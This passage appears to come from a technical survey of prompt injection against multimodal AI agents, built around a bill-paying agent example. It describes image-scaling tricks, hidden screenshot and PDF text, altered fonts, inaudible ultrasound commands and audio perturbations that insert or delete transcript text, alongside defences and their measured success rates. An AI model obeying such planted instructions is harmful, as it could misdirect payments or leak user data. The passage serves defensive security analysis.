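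The planner still saw the picture in every row, and the attackers had not adapted to any of the defences, so the results can't show how a planner would behave with the transcript alone. The text recogniser was GPT-5-mini, which itself follows instructions, so an adaptive attacker could ask it directly to leave the injection in.

The tests probably made the attacks look stronger by putting the picture in the user's message. The researchers expect attacks to work less well when a picture comes from a tool, because models learn to give tool results less authority. An agent that fetches its own email would normally receive the invoice from a tool.

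### Words that appear when software prepares a picture

Shrinking and enlarging the picture was the best defence on GPT-5.5, but shrinking can also make an attack possible. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once software shrinks them. Many AI products automatically shrink large pictures before passing them to the model.

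Suppose the software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from every block of 16. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the entire small image while changing only about 6% of the large one. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels with unequal weights, so an attacker can change mainly the pixels with the most weight. The changes needed depend on the method, and the security firm's researchers used test patterns to work out which method each product used.

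In one demonstration, a user gave a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Words hidden in the picture made the agent send data from the user's calendar to an attacker's email address. The agent's connection to outside services was set to approve every tool call automatically, so nobody had to confirm the email. The attack also worked on Google Assistant, the Gemini website, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark, among others. Vertex AI Studio still showed the user the original picture while the model received a smaller version.

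A converter can have the same problem, because its software may also shrink the picture. The transcript would then include a sentence that no one could find on the original invoice, and a filter that examined the full-size picture would miss it too. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the exact picture the model receives. Its main advice is to require the user's confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive tool call.

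Screenshots can also carry hidden words, since they copy everything a browser draws, including text too faint for the user to notice. In 2025 the browser company Brave reported that Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, was vulnerable to instructions hidden this way. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes Brave's conclusion that the problem is "systemic" to AI-powered browsers. Brave warns that because the agent works with the user's own logins, just summarising a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data.

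*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, July 2026) describes InkJect, an attack on agents that write software, which the security company DeepKeep announced. The attacker leaves a picture containing near-invisible words in a public code repository, and the agent reads it while working on a feature. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the agent also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. DeepKeep found GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 susceptible to varying degrees. The article gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the attack is.

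Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an attack in which academics in the ASSET Research Group put instructions in an image and mentioned the image in AGENTS.md, a file that tells coding agents how to work on a project. An agent then followed the instructions during a later task. Sood's *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (2026) says that such an image could lead coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

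The agent may treat the picture as authoritative because AGENTS.md mentions it. Liu and colleagues found that models followed commands in page images much more often once the user had given permission, and a project's instruction file could have a similar effect. Converting the picture to text would not help if the file still contained an instruction to follow any commands in that text.

### When a text recogniser fails

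DeepKeep also found that slanting or distorting the words defeated scanners based on text recognition, while the models could still read them. This helps the attacker if the planner also sees the scanned picture, because any text the recogniser misses still reaches the planner. It doesn't help if the planner receives only the recogniser's transcript, since the missed text won't be in it.

A text-first design benefits from some of its recogniser's mistakes, because attackers have to write clearly enough for the software to read. This may also make their words easier for people to notice, although a good recogniser can read lettering that people overlook. The same mistakes affect legitimate documents, so a recogniser that can't read slanted text will also lose parts of a receipt photographed at an angle.

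An image can carry an instruction without containing any words. NVIDIA describes attacks that use rows of emoji-like symbols or rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words. A simple text recogniser would probably return nothing useful from these, but a capable captioner might solve the puzzle and write out, as an ordinary sentence, an instruction that no text filter could have found in the image.

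### Converters that follow instructions

A plain text recogniser outputs the characters it detects and doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't tell it to write a false summary of an invoice. The attacker can still put words on the page for it to copy, or try to make it misread the text already there. Modern recognisers are usually neural networks, so a small change to the image could in principle make one misread a letter or digit, and one wrong digit in an account number would be enough to misdirect a payment.

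Captioners are often general models that follow instructions, so attackers can also write a command on the picture that tells the captioner what to say. Zhu put two such commands on a photograph of a tiger. One told the model to say hello instead of describing the picture, and the other told it to act as if the picture showed a cat. GPT-4 and GPT-4o obeyed both. Two other large models, LLaVA-72B and Qwen-VL-Max, obeyed only the simpler command, and six smaller models obeyed neither.

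All of the smaller models could read the words when asked. So a converter can read text well without tending to follow instructions in it, although a test with one photograph and two commands is weak evidence for choosing a product. Small models, like the captioner that Wu and colleagues controlled, are also easier to download and attack with perturbations.

For the invoice, a plain recogniser therefore seems safer if the agent needs a verbatim transcript. Its output can include the attacker's words, but only those on the page or misreadings of them. A captioner can leave out the grey line, whereas a recogniser would omit it only by mistake, but an attacker has more ways to influence a caption and the developer has less to check it against. Neither choice determines how readily a planner will follow a command that reaches it as text.

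### Checking converters against each other

A developer could run several converters on the same picture and accept only what they agree on. This helps against words that a converter invents, since a perturbation that makes one captioner describe a new bank account may leave another unaffected. It doesn't help against words copied from the picture, because two good recognisers will both find a line of grey text and transcribe it identically.

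Even for invented words, the benefit depends on how often the converters fail together:

$$P(\text{both fooled}) = P(\text{A fooled}) \times P(\text{B fooled} \mid \text{A fooled})$$

An attack that fools each of two converters 38% of the time will fool both about 14% of the time if the failures are independent, but close to 38% of the time if most pictures that fool one also fool the other.

Different converters are unlikely to fail independently. In *Repeat-After-Me*, 43% of the pictures that hijacked Opus 4.7 also hijacked GPT-5.5, although the attackers had not tuned them on GPT-5.5. Choosing converters with different designs should help. With one set of pictures, Yang and colleagues fooled Qwen2.5-VL 21% of the time after tuning on its predecessor, but only 9% to 11% of the time after tuning on unrelated models. But an attacker who knows which converters a firm uses can tune a picture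 on all of them at once, as Wu and colleagues did with their four encoders.

The checker must also avoid relying on information the attacker has corrupted. Wu and colleagues added a model that reviewed the agent's work using the same captions and could send it back for a second attempt. With captions the attacker had not altered, the reviewer reduced hijacked tasks from 31% to 25%. With the attacker's captions, it approved more of the harmful work and sometimes asked for changes the attacker wanted, and the rate rose to 36%, higher than with no reviewer.

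Agreement is easier to use when the answers are short. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) tested a version that uses a single image model. A language model rewords the question in five ways and splits each rewording into three simpler questions. The image model answers them all, and the final answer is the one that most of the five rewordings lead to.

They tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with perturbations meant to cause wrong answers of any kind. On questions about pictures, the attack cut accuracy from 86% to 45%, and the voting brought it back to 75%. When attackers took the rewriting into account, accuracy was still between 70% and 74%. For captions, where a language model had to merge the answers into a description, the method recovered only about a fifth of the quality lost to the attack. On a larger version of the model, the method also increased the time per picture from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds.

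The bill-paying agent could apply the same idea by using two unrelated converters to extract the amount on the invoice and sending the page to a clerk if the results differ. Making both converters output the same wrong amount is probably much harder than making their outputs differ.

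## Whether a transcript removes attacks carried by sound

Transcribing audio does not stop a plainly spoken command. Suppose a supplier leaves the bill-paying agent a voice message, and a second voice on the recording tells AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. A good speech recogniser will include that command in the transcript. Transcription may even make the command more effective, since models follow written instructions more readily than spoken ones. But it also discards the sound, which some attacks depend on.

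### Chained and direct voice agents

In a chained voice agent, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model acts on it. A direct speech model takes in the sound itself, as audio tokens or numerical features. According to *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), developers moved towards direct models because chained agents lose acoustic information and respond slowly.

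The two designs can behave very similarly. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared direct models with chains built on the same language models. Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its chain, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. Chains did better in background noise.

Direct models can be attacked with audio that contains no spoken command. AudioHijack, an attack by Chen and colleagues, alters a recording in a way that sounds like room echo. The alteration makes the model write the attacker's instruction into its reply and then act on it, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' doctored sounds did in 2023. The attacker controls only the recording and doesn't know what the user will ask about it. Across 13 open models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

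Three of those models could call tools, and altered recordings made them download files or email the user's calendar entries to a stranger. Recordings that had worked on the open models also triggered the harmful tool calls on commercial voice agents, 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent and 65% and 41% of the time on two of Mistral's.

A transcript would probably stop AudioHijack, because the planner never receives the altered sound and a recogniser that the attacker hasn't targeted should transcribe the original speech. Chen and colleagues did not test this. An attacker who knew about the recogniser could tune the recording against it instead.

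Transcription also removes the effect of how a request is spoken, which matters mostly for jailbreaks. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), harmful spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time unmodified and 45.8% of the time when the attacker tried different acoustic versions of each one. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that one kind of jailbreak story worked on GPT-4o Realtime 44% of the time as text and 58% as audio on one benchmark, but that audio worked slightly less well than text on Qwen2.5-Omni.

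| Attack | Chained agent | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly spoken command | The recogniser copies it into the transcript | The model hears it, but may obey it less often than text |
| Speech shifted to ultrasound | The microphone turns it back into speech | The same |
| Sound tuned on a recogniser | It can add, replace or delete text | It may have no effect |
| Sound tuned on a direct model | The transcript probably leaves it out | It can trigger tool calls |
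| Delivery that weakens refusals | The transcript leaves it out | It can work |

### Commands played while the user is talking

*Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026) tested commands that a stranger plays near a device while its user is speaking to an agent. The attacker cannot inspect the model, control the user's speech or time the sound precisely. The researchers disguised each command in ten ways and opened it with words resembling a system notice, so the agent would take it for a newer instruction. They tested 11 models that take in sound directly, in a simulated environment that recorded which tools the models called. Another model helped judge the results.

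The average attack success rate was 49%. It was highest on Gemini 3 Pro, at 69%, and lowest on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42% of the users' own requests even without an attack, so it may simply be worse at following spoken instructions. Across all the models, the attacks also reduced the share of user requests completed from 76% to 25%, which might alert a user that something was wrong.

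The researchers' defence, CADV, separates the recording into two tracks and ignores the second if it is very quiet. Otherwise, it compares the voices on the two tracks. If they differ, CADV transcribes the second track with a speech recogniser and blocks the request if the transcript contains meaningful words.

| Disguise | Attack success without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 81.55% | 33.95% |
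| Pulses | 75.50% | 25.09% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% |
| High frequency | 70.55% | 2.32% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% |
| Noise-like texture | 48.95% | 6.18% |
| Changed speed | 42.32% | 20.36% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 32.95% | 2.32% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.59% | 0.68% |
| Whispering | 5.77% | 0.55% |

In a physical test at half a metre, the average attack success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. In another test, 20 volunteers talked to a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, while hidden commands played. Ultrasonic attacks worked about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. When the commands were in dialect, people often heard a voice but did not understand the command.

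The study did not test a chained agent, but many of these commands would probably survive transcription, because a multilingual recogniser is built to transcribe foreign languages, dialects and fast speech. A recogniser that handles only the user's language might garble a foreign command, which would help protect the agent.

CADV's results give some evidence about the stranger disguises, because CADV blocks a command only after a recogniser has produced text for it. It nearly eliminated the high-frequency attacks, so the recogniser must have produced some text for almost all of those that had worked without it. But that text may have been wrong, and a recogniser working on the unseparated recording might pick up only the louder voice.

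### From DolphinAttack to silencing Whisper

Attacks on speech recognisers are older than today's agents. In 2017, *DolphinAttack* demonstrated voice commands that people cannot hear. The attacker uses a recorded voice $m(t)$ to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$, above 20 kHz:

$$x(t) = [1 + m(t)]\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

A microphone does not respond perfectly in proportion to the sound, so its output also contains a small amount of $x(t)^2$. Squaring the signal gives

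$$x(t)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}[1 + m(t)]^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}[1 + m(t)]^2\cos(4\pi f_c t)$$

The device filters out the last term, which is still ultrasonic. The rest contains $m(t)$, the original voice, at audible frequencies. The command so becomes normal speech inside the microphone, before any recogniser or direct model receives it, and a transcript will include it.

The ultrasound attack worked on Siri, Alexa, Google Now and several other assistants, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023). A portable version needed only a smartphone and less than $3 of extra parts. But the attacker has to be within about 175 cm, according to *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). The defence belongs in the hardware or the signal processing. One detector, EarArray, recognised inaudible commands with 99% accuracy by using the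 fact that ultrasound fades faster than audible sound.

Carlini and Wagner (2018) instead made small changes to a recording so that a recogniser called DeepSpeech transcribed it as text they chose. According to *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), each change worked for only one recording, covered its whole length and had to line up with it exactly, and the attack was not shown to work when the recording was played aloud. These limits make the attack impractical against live speech, but they don't affect an attacker who sends the bill-paying agent an audio file, because that attacker controls the whole recording. The attacker still needs a suitable recogniser to tune the changes on.

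Later attacks did not require knowing the recording in advance. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper writes one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Raina and colleagues made a 0.64-second sound that causes Whisper to produce that token immediately. When they added it to the start of other recordings, Whisper produced an empty transcript more than 97% of the time. Raina and Gales then used a similar sound to make Whisper translate speech it had been told to transcribe.

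Deleting speech can be as harmful as adding it. If a supplier calls to say an invoice is a duplicate and the recogniser transcribes nothing, the agent may pay twice.

### Current recognisers and playback through the air

*GhostPrefix*, published in October 2026, extended these attacks to 13 open recognisers from four families. The attacker plays a sound lasting about a second just before someone speaks. One version inserts a chosen phrase before the speaker's real words in the transcript. It worked 97.6% of the time on average when the researchers added the sound to files digitally. Another version replaces the whole transcript with a chosen sentence, and it worked 93.4% of the time on the eight recognisers tested.

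The attack also worked through a loudspeaker. The researchers trained the sounds to withstand echoes, background noise and the limits of ordinary loudspeakers, then played them near a laptop in an office, a flat and a car. The sounds added a phrase 91.5% of the time and replaced the transcript 89.5% of the time, but indoors the loudspeaker was only 10 to 20 cm from the laptop. The sounds imitated phone notifications and car horns, but listeners rated their naturalness at 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for real sounds.

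In one demonstration, a user asked a voice assistant for the capital of the United States. The planted sound inserted a request for a wrong answer into the transcript, and the assistant named Albuquerque. In another, a note-taking tool recorded a meeting cancellation that nobody had mentioned. These are single examples, but they show a text model acting on words that existed only in the transcript.

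The main limitation is that Liu and colleagues made a separate sound for each recogniser, with full access to its internals. They did not test whether the sounds also work on commercial recognisers. In the Albuquerque example, Zoom was transcribing the same conversation, and its transcript did not include the planted phrase.

Evidence from other attacks suggests that errors are easier to transfer between recognisers than chosen text. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), recordings altered to confuse a small version of Whisper also confused smaller and larger versions. *TransferBreaker* (2026) studies transfer to recognisers that companies have fine-tuned for their own use. Both papers cover only digital attacks that cause errors, not attacks that insert a chosen sentence. An attacker who wants one exact sentence from an unknown recogniser therefore has a harder job, though it becomes much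 easier if the firm uses an unmodified open model.

Simple audio processing can also help. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) found that attacks played through the air and recorded on an iPhone failed completely after small changes to the audio. Passing the sound through EnCodec, a neural compression system, stopped nearly all attacks. These defences may work less well on the GhostPrefix sounds, which were trained to withstand several common distortions, although short clicks or claps noticeably reduced the sounds' success.

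### Sentences nobody said

Recognisers also invent text without any attacker. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short interview recordings twice in 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. The researchers looked for extra text that differed between the two runs, checked the results by hand, and found invented phrases or sentences in 187 recordings (1.4%). This method would have missed inventions that were the same in both runs.

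The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Whisper added violence to harmless stories, made up names and illnesses, and directed listeners to websites that nobody had mentioned. It invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses.

The recordings averaged about ten seconds. If every ten seconds of a one-minute voice message had the same independent 1.4% chance of producing invented text, about 8% of such messages would contain some. This estimate is rough because the data come from a 2023 version of Whisper and an unusual group of speakers.

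More recent measurements focus on audio with no speech, where any text the recogniser produces is wrong. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of clips of quiet room noise, 89.9% of clips of other non-speech sounds and 97.0% of music clips. Newer recognisers do better but still make this mistake. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of noise recordings, and FunASR for 29.3%. The two studies used different recordings, so their figures are not directly comparable.

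Training a recogniser to output no text when there is no speech can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, but it caught 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence and spoken examples of the phrases it tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and caught 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices.

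Most invented text would not affect the bill-paying agent. Whisper often adds a line thanking people for watching, for example, which would not prompt a payment. But an invented name could lead the agent to the wrong supplier, and an invented web address could send it to a site that a criminal has registered. The problem is worse when the recording is of the user, because the agent has good reason to trust the user's words. OpenClaw uses the transcript as the message's command text, so an invented sentence would carry the user's authority.

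### Confidence scores and second opinions

A speech recogniser can output confidence scores with its transcript. Whisper produces an average log-probability for the words and a separate probability that there was no speech. By default, it discards a segment as silence only when the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1, which *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) gives as the thresholds in the original software. A log-probability of −1 corresponds to about 37% per token, so a fluent invented sentence can pass even when the no-speech probability is high.

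Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models, does not offer Whisper's confidence thresholds. A firm that moved its recogniser to vLLM could lose this protection even if it kept the same model.

Confidence scores are less useful against attackers. A clearly spoken command should score high because the recogniser has transcribed it correctly. The GhostPrefix sounds are tuned to make the attacker's text as probable as possible, which tends to raise the score a developer would check. A low score is a good reason to ask the user to repeat something, but the score doesn't measure whether the agent should obey the transcribed text.

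Comparing two recognisers is more useful against invented or planted text but, as with images, it doesn't help against words that are really in the input. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text by looking for differences between transcripts, and an agent could do the same before making a payment. *Muting Whisper* also suggests using several different models as a defence. However, Zolkepli points out that Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper and the data behind two NVIDIA recognisers all derive from Whisper's transcripts, so these systems may share some of its tendencies.

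### Speaker labels and voice checks

Speaker labels mark which voice said each part of a transcript. They could show the planner that the instruction to change the bank account came from a different person than the rest of the message, but not which person the agent should obey. The labels should be passed separately from the words, since otherwise someone could say a name aloud and have it look like a label.

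Voice verification tries to answer that question. A model turns each voice into a list of numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and software measures how closely they match:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\|e_1\|\,\|e_2\|}$$

The software treats two voices as coming from the same person if their similarity is above a threshold. Usually one of them is a sample the user recorded earlier. CADV compares the voices within a single recording, so it doesn't need an earlier sample and suits shared devices and new users.

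CADV's drawback is that it treats other people's conversation as suspicious. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests in stations, traffic, buses and parks, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. Its designers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, which would mean many interruptions in a busy office.

Voice checks also fail if the attacker replays a recording of the user or clones the user's voice. The GhostPrefix sounds resemble a notification or a car horn, and the user speaks straight afterwards, so a check on the whole recording could correctly recognise the user even though the transcript contains a sentence the user never said.

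An attacker who has tampered with the speech recogniser can add instructions to the transcript without imitating anyone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes speech models trained to add a bank-transfer instruction whenever a particular person speaks. The attackers needed only two minutes of that person's real speech, and the models rarely added the instruction for other speakers. An ordinary text agent that received the transcripts could be led to make the transfer. Voice verification would approve the request, because the speaker really is the user. The bill-paying agent would be better protected by showing the user the payee and amount on a screen before each transfer than by checking the voice again.

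## Whether text taken from a file matches what a person sees

Many files already contain text, so a converter can copy it without recognising any letters or speech. This avoids misread digits and attacks tuned on a text recogniser. But the stored text can differ from what a person sees when the file is open, and an attacker can choose both. If the invoice is a PDF, the clerk might see a bill for €1,240 while the planner receives a bill for €12,400, with no suspicious line on the page.

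### Stored text and the drawn page

A PDF consists largely of drawing instructions. The file stores each word as numeric codes, and a font supplies the shape to draw for each code. A program that extracts text usually looks up the letter for each code in a separate table in the file. This table exists so that people can search text set in unusual fonts and have it read aloud. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) points out that the table can assign any letter to a code, whatever shape the font draws. Nothing in the PDF standard requires the extracted text to match the drawn page.

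A web page's HTML contains the words, and style rules determine their colour, size and position, and whether the browser shows them. A simple extractor keeps the words and ignores the styles, so its output can include words the browser hides.

### Where the two readings differ

The easiest ways to hide text are to make it white on a white page, shrink it until it is too small to see, place it beyond the edge of the page or cover it with a picture. The words stay in the file, and most extractors return them. PDFs can also have layers that a viewer switches on and off, such as the wiring on a building plan. Some extractors return text from layers that are off.

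Some text in a file isn't meant to appear on the page. Comments in HTML are notes for programmers, alternative text describes pictures for people who can't see them, and metadata holds details such as titles and keywords. The extractor determines whether any of this reaches the planner. A PDF can also attach replacement text to a passage for screen readers, and some extractors return it instead of the visible words. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows "SAFE" and the extractor returns "FRAUD".

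Fonts can have the same effect. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) describes altering a font file so that the code for one letter draws the shape of another. Replacement text and altered fonts can both make the extracted text differ from words that are fully visible, so a search for hidden text finds nothing. An extractor can also return visible words in the wrong order. For example, if a file stores a table column by column, a price may end up next to the wrong item.

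Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters, and a sequence of them can encode a message. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports testing 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 were invisible in all three, though some may be visible in other programs.

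### A page about bins and an algebra quiz

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes publishing a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Five were hidden, one each in an HTML comment, alternative text, a block the browser did not display, white text and a one-pixel element. The sixth was in a visible note. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to a stranger, start another agent and say that a £52 subscription was free.

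Text extraction removed the comment and the alternative text. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary text, though a person could not see three of them. Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. In all three cases, the model gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted and ignored them.

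This was one page on one home system, and the instructions had little to do with bins, which probably made them easy to recognise. Once an agent has read a web page, Saxton uses a separate program to block any tool call that would write, send or run something, rather than relying on the model to refuse.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) reports an experiment with two algebra quizzes that looked identical when printed. Both showed five problems and an optional challenge, but the second PDF also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem, a request for the solver's identity and a request involving a cryptographic signature. Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, each received the two quizzes in separate sessions, with a request for a complete answer sheet.

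Both assistants solved the sixth problem, $t^2 - 11t + 24 = 0$, which appeared only in the second file. They ignored the signature request and did not visibly answer the question about their identity. Claude noted that the problem was missing from the printed page but said it had included it for completeness. One run per assistant and quiz is too few to estimate how often this happens.

Howard's sixth problem looked like part of the job, which may be why it worked when the odder requests did not. An invisible extra charge on an invoice could work the same way. Claude's note also suggests that even if a model notices a mismatch, something still has to stop the agent from acting on the mismatched text.

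### Hidden text in real emails, papers and websites

Attackers have already tried something much like the invoice example. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes examples collected by the security company Barracuda. One invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the AI summarising it to add an urgent task to change the supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might have sent money to the attacker.

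Other attackers target agents that can pay on their own. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake documentation page containing instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The security company Zscaler tested an agent on this page with 26 models, and four made the payment.

Hidden text can also spread between documents. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which hidden instructions in one document can make the assistant copy them into the document it is writing. The copied instructions can then affect the next person who uses Copilot with that document.

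Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* quotes a report that found hidden prompts requesting favourable reviews in 17 papers, with lead authors from 14 institutions. Such prompts may have little effect. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one on two papers, the model still listed weaknesses in both.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers put instructions in the submitted PDFs that would subtly influence any review written by a language model. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the organisers identified hundreds of reviewers and rejected just under 500 papers. A paper could therefore contain hidden instructions that its author never wrote.

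In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million, and found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers. People could not see about 87% of the 15,387 injections in the combined collection. About half were in response headers, which servers send along with a page and browsers don't display. Many site owners were trying to deter or detect AI scrapers rather than steal from anyone. The search would have missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages and text inside images.

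The researchers also tested 100 of these injections on 13 models that were summarising the pages. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when given plain text and 1.1% when given a structured snapshot of the page as the browser displayed it. The plain-text figure may understate the danger of extraction, because stripping a page to text normally removes instructions in headers and comments. Plain text also doesn't show that the remaining instructions were invisible on the page.

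### What PDF parsers return

Liu and Ming measured how often PDF software returns text that differs from the page. They made 25 kinds of test file and ran them through 16 programs and services that extract text. Every kind caused at least one of them to return altered or hidden text. Adobe Acrobat returned such text from nine kinds, the fewest of any, and PDFium, which displays PDFs in Google Chrome, returned it from 22.

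They then asked seven commercial AI services to summarise or answer questions about such files, this time containing false facts instead of commands. Depending on the service, 12 to 21 of the 25 kinds worked at least once in ten attempts, and most of these worked at least eight times. When the researchers removed the trick and kept the rest of the file, the false answer did not appear in any of 1,260 runs.

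The results depended heavily on the software that prepared the file for the model. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 kinds through OpenAI's own service and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were vulnerable to the same 15. A developer therefore has to test the whole service, and repeat the tests when the provider changes how it reads files.

Some services remove obvious hidden paragraphs, but an attacker may need to hide only a few characters. Kimi K2.6 largely ignored hidden paragraphs, but when it returned a visible reference code, it often included a hidden suffix. In the same way, a hidden zero could change the amount on the invoice from €1,240 to €12,400. An injection filter would not catch this, because the planner would receive an ordinary amount.

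### Three ways to convert the invoice

A converter could copy the stored text, draw the page and recognise the words on it, or do both and flag any differences.

| Content of the invoice | Copy the stored text | Draw the page and recognise its text | Do both and compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible grey line | Copies it | Usually copies it | Finds no difference |
| White, tiny, covered or off-page text | Usually copies it | Leaves it out, except for some near-white text | Flags most of it |
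| Hidden layers, comments, alternative text and metadata | Depends on the parser | Leaves them out | Flags whatever the parser copied |
| Altered fonts or replacement text | Often returns the attacker's words | Returns the printed words | Flags the difference |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Usually copies them | Leaves them out | Flags them unless the comparison ignores them |
| Words in a scan or logo | Misses them | Copies them | May flag an honest file |

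Drawing the page is the strongest of the three methods for dealing with text that people can't see, if the agent uses the recognised text. It doesn't remove the grey line, and it brings in words inside pictures, including faint ones. It can also introduce errors, such as a misread digit in the amount.

The protection depends on rendering every page as an image. None of the 25 kinds of attack file worked on Gemini 3's web chat when the document had 1, 40 or 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked, probably because the service had switched to extracting the stored text. It gave the user no sign of the change. An attacker could therefore pad an invoice with a hundred pages of terms and conditions to try to get past the protection.

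Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, presents a tool that does both conversions and looks for differences:

1. It extracts each block of stored text and looks for wording similar to a short list of known injections.
2. If it finds any, it draws that part of the page and runs a text recogniser on it.
3. It flags suspicious phrases that are in the stored text but not in the recognised text.

The tool found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that contained them. Murray then ran it on 3,257 accepted conference papers, and it raised three false alarms. Two came from non-English letters that the recogniser misread, and one from very small print. The recogniser could read near-white text that people could not see, so Murray had the tool blur low-contrast areas first.

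The low false alarm rate depends partly on the first step, which ignores any text that doesn't resemble a known injection. That step would probably ignore a hidden zero too. The bill-paying agent could instead extract the amount, date and supplier from both versions and send the invoice to a clerk if any of them differ. That would catch the hidden zero however the attacker hid it, as long as the recogniser read the printed amount correctly.

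A detector can also inspect the file before a converter discards the evidence. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested this in *CrackedPDFs* on one-page PDFs they had generated. PromptGuard, which saw only the extracted text, caught about 25% of the hidden injections. A detector that also used the file's structure caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. But when an acrostic spelled out the instruction, a kind of attack left out of its training, it ranked the attacked file as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers did not test adaptive attackers or real-world PDFs.

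### Honest files that look suspicious

Many harmless PDFs store text that differs from what the page shows. Liu and Ming built a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 tricks and ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. It flagged 6.81% of the papers because of their fonts. They checked 30 of these by hand and found them all harmless. Most came from TeX, typesetting software that often leaves out the table linking codes to letters. The scanner also flagged columns and tables, because their reading order can be ambiguous.

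Each of the four types of warning appeared on between 0.24% and 1.53% of the web PDFs. If invoices resembled those files, a firm receiving 1,000 honest invoices a month would have to check between 15 and 27 by hand, depending on how often the same invoice triggered more than one warning. The number could be higher, since most invoices contain a table.

A rule against all invisible text would cause more trouble than comparing the extracted text with the visible page, because it would reject ordinary searchable scans. These usually store the recognised words as invisible text behind the picture of the page, so that people can search and copy them. A comparison is less likely to flag these scans because the words should match, apart from recognition errors. Replacement text for screen readers can also differ from the visible text for legitimate reasons, for example when it spells out an abbreviation.

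Processing time may explain why some services don't draw every page. On the academic papers, the scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per file, while drawing and recognising the pages took over 20 seconds. That difference matters to a company processing millions of uploads, but the small firm would need less than six hours of computing a month for 1,000 files, even at 20 seconds each. One-page invoices should also be much faster to process than papers.

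### Files that attack the parser

A malicious file can also exploit a bug in the parser before a model reads any of the text. NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a critical flaw in Apache Tika, a widely used program that extracts text from many kinds of file. In 2025, an attacker could exploit the flaw by putting a specially made form inside a PDF.

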